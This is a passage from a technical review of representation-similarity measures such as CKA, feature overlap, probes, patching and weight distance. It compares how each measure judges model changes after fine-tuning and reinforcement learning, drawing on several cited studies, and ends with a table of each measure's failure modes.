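| Six pairs of SFT runs (ceiling) | 0.94–0.96, average 0.95 |

The score is 89% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, or (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50). SFT changed this layer more than the repeated SFT runs differ from one another, but much less than separately trained models differ. When the researcher recalculates the scores on 100 random halves of the texts, the gap between the SFT runs' average similarity to the base model and their average similarity to one another stays between 0.04 and 0.06, so the choice of texts doesn't explain it. With four runs, the p-value can't be below 1/5, and the researcher should say so. SFT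 also lowered CKA more than the matched noise did, which suggests its changes were concentrated in the directions where the activations vary most.

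## Where the measures disagree about the same models

Two measures can give opposite results for the same pair of checkpoints, even with good baselines. Studies that applied several measures to the same models provide the most useful evidence on why, because differences in training can't explain the disagreement.

### Similar activations, different features

CLIP represents images and captions in one activation space. It classifies an image by finding the class description, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector is closest to the image's. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to fine-tune the part of CLIP that processes images. They compared plain fine-tuning with several methods that limit how much the model changes. One penalizes the squared distance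 between an image's old and new activations. Another penalizes features that fire for an image but were inactive for it in the original model.

All the feature measurements use one dictionary from the original model, with 2,048 features and 16 active per image.

| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 0.19 |
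| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Penalty on distance | 1.00 | 23% | 0.67 |
| Penalty on new features | 0.99 | 25% | 0.78 |

With the distance penalty, CKA shows no change, yet about three of the 16 features active for a typical image are different. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, whereas feature overlap counts a barely active feature as much as the strongest one. If the change were random noise with the same distribution of variance as the activations, a CKA of at least 0.995 would limit it to about 0.5% of the activations' variance. The dictionary fails to explain 22% of that variance, so a change much smaller than the dictionary's error could alter which of the weaker features make the top 16.

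Morelli and colleagues conclude that the model adapted the features it uses. But some features may have been replaced only because they were nearly tied with others for a place in the top K, which can happen in any TopK dictionary. Adding noise to the original activations, equal in size to the change from training, would show how many replacements to expect from near-ties alone.

The models' accuracy doesn't clearly support either measure. The model with the distance penalty improved from 68.3% to 82.8% on ImageNet, but the training also adjusted the classifier that reads the activations. With CLIP's original classification method, the model's average accuracy on four other image collections rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, which fits the high CKA better.

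Both CKA and feature overlap suggest that little of the original representation remained after plain fine-tuning. But a plainly fine-tuned model from an earlier paper still averaged 83.1% on the same four collections using the original class descriptions. Those descriptions work like frozen probes, which detect only changes along their own directions.

The ranking of the two penalties also depends on the measure. The penalty on new features preserved more of the active features, but it made their strengths more uneven, which feature overlap does not measure. The entropy of the feature strengths fell from 2.63 to 2.36 under this penalty, but only to 2.60 under the distance penalty.

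### Close in weights or close in activations

*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints of a small transformer that fills in missing database cells. All four started from the same random weights and had the same training budget, but each learned from databases made by a different generator. The checkpoints come from separate training runs rather than successive stages of one run, but their shared starting weights make them comparable.

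The models trained on data from the PluRel and RDB-PFN generators were comparatively close in weights, but their average CKA over the last six layers was only 0.71. The models trained on RelDiff and GRDM data had the highest CKA of any pair, at 0.82, and the GRDM and RDB-PFN models had the lowest, at 0.41. Weight distance counts a change whether or not it affects what the network computes on any input. CKA depends on which inputs the researchers choose, in this case about 20,000 cells from real databases.

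Neither grouping predicted which models relied on the links between tables, such as a link between a purchase in one table and a customer in another. To test this reliance, Dubey and colleagues shuffled the links in a real database without changing the cells' contents and measured how much worse the models became at filling in missing cells.

| Training data | CKA with RelDiff model, last six layers | Increase in loss after shuffling |
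|---|---|---|
| RelDiff | | 83.6% |
| GRDM | 0.82 | 5.3% |
| PluRel | 0.81 | 6.1% |
| RDB-PFN | 0.59 | 3.4% |
| None (random weights) | | 4.9% |

The model most similar to the RelDiff model by CKA was hardly more sensitive to the links than an untrained network. Turning off the module that gathers information from linked rows raised the RelDiff model's loss from 0.241 to 0.368 but changed the other trained models' losses by at most 0.003. Two models can arrange cells in similar patterns even if one uses linked rows and the other relies on the cell's own row.

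Attention patterns were equally misleading. In both the RelDiff and GRDM models, this module put about 40% of its attention on a single linked cell. Probes for properties such as which table a cell belongs to were already near their maximum accuracy in the untrained network, because the residual stream carries the input forward.

The study used only one training run per generator, and the GRDM data was missing its text columns. Relying on links also didn't always help, since shuffling them lowered the RelDiff model's loss on one of three databases.

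### Nearly identical activations after reinforcement learning

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning. On the XSTest safety prompts, the average cosine similarity between the base and trained models' activations was at least 0.9998. The activations moved by 0.6% to 1.8% of their length, and the AUC of a frozen probe for harmful requests changed by at most 0.002. Distilled models' activations had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the same base models. Tsatsos warns against generalizing from these nearly unchanged reinforcement learning checkpoints to reinforcement learning as a whole.

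A model's behavior can change even when the cosine is this high. Suppose the final activation has a length of 100, and the output vectors of two equally likely tokens differ by a vector of length 1. If training moves the activation by 1.8 along that vector, perpendicular to the activation, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.9998. But the gap between the two logits grows by 1.8 (ignoring the final normalization), which changes the odds between the tokens from 50:50 to 86:14.

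Small changes also accumulate as a model writes. If training changes the chosen token at one position in 1,000, about 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one changed token, which may alter the rest of the answer. Tsatsos's models only read short prompts, so this test couldn't detect a difference that first appears partway through a written solution.

*PRISM* (2026) found nearly identical representations before and after reinforcement learning, although the models' benchmark scores had risen. It ran the same texts through both checkpoints, averaged the activations over all tokens, and got a CKA of about 1.0 at every layer. The paper attributes all the change in activation geometry to the earlier mid-training stage. That may be true of the averages, but averaging can hide a change at a few important tokens. If training moves the activation of one token in 100 by its whole length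 and leaves the others alone, the average moves by only about 1%.

Models that learn a task equally well can also differ greatly in their similarity to the base model, so a similarity score doesn't measure how much a model has learned. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning at similar accuracy on a new task. A version of CKA limited to nearest neighbors was 0.94 between the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning, while the SFT models diverged substantially.

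Reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model's representations nearly identical either. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained a model to use tools with GRPO and found that CKA between the trained and original models fell steadily from earlier to later layers. It measured CKA on tool-use problems like those in training, which may have revealed changes that general text would not. Different training settings could also explain why its results differ from those of *PRISM*.

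A causal test suggests that the small changes that produce the gain from reinforcement learning can lie outside the directions with the most variance, which dominate CKA. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) exchanged only eight dimensions of the activations at each layer between an original model and its reinforcement-learning version as they generated answers. The trained model's accuracy was 0.411 without patching. Putting the original model's component into it lowered accuracy by 0.117 more than doing the same with a subspace chosen by principal component analysis.

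### When a causal test agrees with CKA

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used CKA, probes, stitching and patching to study how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, have public base and SFT checkpoints. CKA between checkpoints was 0.97 to 0.999 for activations at the text, but had medians of 0.65 to 0.85 at the position that produces the answer.

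Patching showed the same contrast in the middle of the network. The table gives results for Apertus at layer 16. Accuracy is the separation between AI and human texts in standard deviations, so 0 means guessing and a negative value means the model ranks the texts backwards.

| Inserted activations | Base model receiving SFT activations | SFT model receiving base activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
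| Text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Question after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Activations at the text looked alike in the two checkpoints, and exchanging them had almost no effect. Exchanging activations at the question transferred the whole difference, and in one direction more than the whole. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2. In all six model families in the study, frozen probes also lost little accuracy at the text but much more at the answer position, especially in the upper third of the network. In the Gemma 3 models, however, CKA was lower even at the text, with medians of 0.80 to 0.83, so the probes suggested less change there than CKA did. Much of that change probably lay outside the directions the probes use.

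Patching disagreed with CKA in the lower layers of Apertus. Inserting the base model's text activations into the SFT model at layers 4 to 12 transferred 30% to 64% of the difference between the checkpoints, so a change that mattered had occurred despite the high CKA. Laubrock notes that CKA is biased upward here because the comparison used only 238 texts for about 4,000 dimensions. Unrelated activations spread evenly over those dimensions would score about 0.94. Unrelated real activations would score lower, as the low scores at the answer position confirm, but a score of 0.97 is still weak evidence that nothing changed.

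The null result at layer 16 is also limited, because the question's activations already contain information from the receiver's own text activations in lower layers. Replacing the text activations at layer 16 doesn't remove that information.

#### Two probes, opposite results

Laubrock also tested whether models recognize the truth of negated statements about geography. A new probe fitted to each Apertus checkpoint separated true from false statements perfectly before and after SFT. The base model's own answers ranked the statements backwards, with a separation of −0.88, while the SFT model answered perfectly.

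A probe fitted on statements without negation gave a different result. When Laubrock applied it to the negated statements, the separation was −1.43 in the base model and +3.05 in the SFT model. The base model's general truth direction apparently encoded whether a city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". A probe fitted on negated statements can use any direction that separates them, so it shows no change even though the answers have reversed. The probe fitted on statements without negation tests whether a direction already used for truth also accounts for negation.

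### Layers that change and layers that matter

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between how much a layer changed and how much a task depended on it (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured the KL divergence between attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, and added up the attribution scores of the 400 most important edges in the fine-tuned model.

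The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest attribution scores, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship as weak. They checked the scores by patching in activations from corrupted inputs. Patching the 400 selected edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for random edges.

The large changes may still have been important, because an attribution score measures how much the fine-tuned model uses a layer, including work that the layer already did before fine-tuning. The attention comparison has a different weakness, since it counts a shift toward a token even if that token contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Patching the most-changed layers between the two checkpoints would test the effect of the changes more directly.

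*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a model trained with GRPO on a board game. After training, the direction for whose turn it was no longer dominated the variance in the middle layers, though probes could still decode the turn perfectly. Steering along this direction never switched the output from one player's moves to the other's, at any layer or strength. Very large random vectors did disrupt the output, so adding vectors could affect the computation. A measure weighted by variance could therefore register a major change that has no effect on which player's move the model chooses.

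### How each measure can mislead

The table lists the failures above along with those from earlier sections. A measure gives a false sign of persistence when its score stays high despite a real change, and a false sign of loss when a harmless change makes the mechanism look different. The earlier table on activation similarity covers CCA, Procrustes, RSA and neighbor overlap.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | False sign of persistence | False sign of loss |
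|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update sparsity | Which stored weights changed | Size and effect of each change | One edited weight reverses an answer | Tiny changes reach every weight |
| Relative displacement | Total size of the weight change | Its direction | A small change affects outputs strongly | The next layer undoes a rotation |
| Spectral drift | Singular values of the weights | Rotation of singular vectors | RLVR improves reasoning through rotation | A later normalization cancels a rescaling |
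| Leverage | Output change per unit of weight change | How the model produces the output | Counting replaces sorting without changing the answers | The same circuit grows stronger |
| Activation cosine | Old and new activation for each token | Which directions later layers use | A small shift changes a close choice between tokens | Later layers ignore a large shift |
| CKA | Pairwise similarities between inputs | Rotations and most low-variance content | Training replaces 99 of 100 directions, all with low variance | One token moves very far |
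| Feature overlap, fixed dictionary | Which old features fire | Strength of firing and features outside the dictionary | Old features together rebuild a new one | Near-ties swap the weakest features |
| Matching of separate dictionaries | Feature directions or firing | How later layers use a feature | Both dictionaries keep their shared starting vectors | Different seeds produce different features |
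| Crosscoder | Decoder vectors for shared firing strengths | Changes after the chosen layer | A narrow change explains too little variance to earn a feature | An L1 penalty removes a weak decoder vector |
| Circuit overlap | Important components or edges | Their strength and what they compute | The same heads do different work | New prompts change the edges near the cutoff |
| Patching between checkpoints | Whether one checkpoint can use the other's activations | How the donor computed them | A late activation already contains the answer | The activations change scale |
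| Stitching with a fitted map | Whether a map makes activations usable | Differences the map can cancel | The map matches unrelated clusters to the right labels | The fitting text misses the relevant directions |
| Frozen probe | Position along an old direction | Whether the model uses that direction | Later layers stop using the property | The information moves to another direction |
| Refitted probe | Whether any direction separates the classes | Whether that direction is the old one | The input alone supplies the information | The property remains but is no longer linearly readable |
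| Steering vector | Behavior after adding an old direction | Whether the model normally uses that direction | The vector directly promotes the expected word | Larger activations make the old strength too weak |
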